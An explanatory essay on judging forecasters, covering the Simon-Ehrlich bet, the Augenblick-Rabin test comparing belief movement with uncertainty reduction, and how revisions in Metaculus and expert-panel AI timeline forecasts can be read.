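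Alexander suspects that when people are asked how long AI will take to reach a milestone, they give a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If people say "about six years" for any moderately hard problem, those who said it in 2016 look prescient and those who said it in 2022 look foolish, even though neither group knew more.

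A 1980 bet on metal prices had the same weakness. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarce and expensive, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. They bet on how the inflation-adjusted prices of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would change over the next ten years, with $200 on each metal. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that the loser paid the change in value of this $1,000 basket. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

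Many people took this as proof that Simon was right about scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5%, and the decade they bet on was among the 15 worst for him. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) sorted the results by starting year. Simon would have won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s but only four of those starting in the 1990s. He would have lost every bet starting in the 2000s, though the data for those didn't yet cover a full decade.

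These reruns don't prove that Ehrlich was right either. The 98 periods overlap heavily, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades. Ehrlich's 61% win rate is equivalent to about six wins in ten, and a fair coin does at least that well 38% of the time. The result also depends on which years are included. *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re-examined* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) finds that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time if war years are left out. There may be good reasons to leave them out, but anyone who does so after seeing the prices is again choosing the period.

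Our World in Data argues that the bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich was a poor test because both men had views about the long run, while prices over ten years depend on recessions and politics. The record since 1900 is better evidence for Simon's view than the bet he won, because metal prices have stayed roughly level even though the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel.

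### A test that needs no outcomes

Before outcomes are known, a reviewer can check how a forecaster's probabilities change over time. By conservation of expected evidence, a rational forecaster's past probabilities shouldn't let anyone predict whether later revisions will go up or down on average.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this into a test of how much people change their minds. They define two quantities for a series of probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁, … , *p*ₜ about one yes-or-no question:

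movement = the sum of the squared changes, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + …

uncertainty reduction = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ).

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. To see why, take a single revision from *p* to *q*. Movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

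The forecaster already knows *p*, and the average of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The same holds for every later revision. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind should therefore be getting closer to certainty on average.

Augenblick and Rabin give an example with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. A tail takes it to 0%, for a movement of 0.0625. A head takes it to 50%, and the second toss then takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

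Now take an invented forecaster who gives the chance of some AI milestone by the end of 2030 and revises it every quarter.

| Date | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | – | 0.2100 |
| April | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| July | 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| October | 60% | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |
| Next January | 40% | 0.0400 | 0.2400 |

The movement is 0.165, but the uncertainty has risen by 0.03. This forecaster seems to overreact to news. Suppose 2030 then ends without the milestone and the probability drops from 40% to 0% in one step. That adds another 0.16, for a total movement of 0.325, about one and a half times the 0.21 we should have expected at the start.

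One series like this proves very little, because movement that averages 0.21 can reach 0.325 fairly often. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement will exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. Someone who swung between 40% and 60% would need 33 swings to reach even 1.31. Too little movement in a single series can never prove anything.

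The test is much stronger with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. But when Augenblick and Rabin studied a large sports betting market and removed very rapid price changes, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal.

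The movement test can miss steady drift. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% and adds five points every month until reaching 100%. Anyone could predict the next revision, so this forecaster is irrational. But the movement, 19 × 0.05² = 0.0475, equals the uncertainty reduction, so the forecaster passes the test. To catch drift, a reviewer has to check whether the average revision is zero, which again takes many questions.

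### Revised dates for AI

Most published AI timelines are dates, and the movement test doesn't work on dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values alone can never show that a forecaster was irrational. We would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was each time.

Medians have a further problem, because a rational forecaster can expect their own median to move. Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening in 2030 and a 40% chance of happening in 2060, and will learn next year which date is right. Their median is 2030 now. Next year it will either stay there or jump to 2060, so they should expect it to rise by 12 years on average, even though nothing is wrong with their forecast.

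Turning the dates into probabilities for a fixed deadline avoids this problem. In March 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested…* (2020) gave a median of 2026 and an upper quartile of 2029. By October 2026, the median had moved to September 2027. If we read a bare year as the middle of that year and draw straight lines between the quartiles, their probability of such a system by the end of 2026 fell from about 54% to about 32%. The movement is 0.05 and the uncertainty reduction is 0.03. The difference is far too small to mean anything, and two snapshots don't show any changes between them.

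The date also slipped by a year or so in 19 months, which isn't suspicious, because a sound forecast tends to move later as time passes without the event. It is odd, though, that a quarter of the October forecast's probability lay before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system would turn out to qualify, and others may not have updated their answers.

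The better-known revision went the other way, when the Metaculus forecast for AGI in Ord's Forethought essay fell from about 50 years away to about five. If a sound forecaster starts with a probability of *p*, the chance that it later reaches a higher value *q* is at most *p* ÷ *q*, since otherwise the average of the later probabilities would be above *p*. The October 2026 quartiles for the Metaculus question on general AI imply about a 70% chance by the end of 2035. If the forecasters had put that chance at 10% when AGI seemed 50 years away, sound forecasters should make a rise this large at most one time in seven.

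That is some evidence that the early forecasts were poor, but it isn't strong. It is one drift about one technology, and people discuss it because it was so large. Metaculus also combines many people's forecasts, and a group's average can move when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. The question on weakly general AI had 1,591 participants in March 2025 and about 1,800 in October 2026.

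The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel avoids that problem by asking the same people again. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

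These are expected values, so the movement test doesn't apply, but we can look at the direction of the revisions. Of the 264 participants, about 40 (15%) raised their answer by more than a point and about 29 (11%) lowered it by that much. Even if they had revised independently, chance could easily produce that split with rises and falls equally likely. But they had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, so their revisions weren't independent, and the panel's rise is closer to one observation than to 264. The panel first gave AGI dates in 2026, so there are no revisions of those dates to examine yet.

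A rise in the panel's average forecast in one survey could be a sound response to surprising news. But if the average rose again in each of the next several surveys, the panel's initial forecast may have been too low.

The movement test would need more data than anyone now publishes about AI. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement across all questions is at least 3. Suppose a forecaster recorded the chance of reaching each of 20 milestones by a fixed deadline. If each forecast changed by ten percentage points every quarter, total movement would reach 3 in just under four years. With changes of five points, it would take 15 years. A firm verdict would take even longer if the same news moved all 20 forecasts together.
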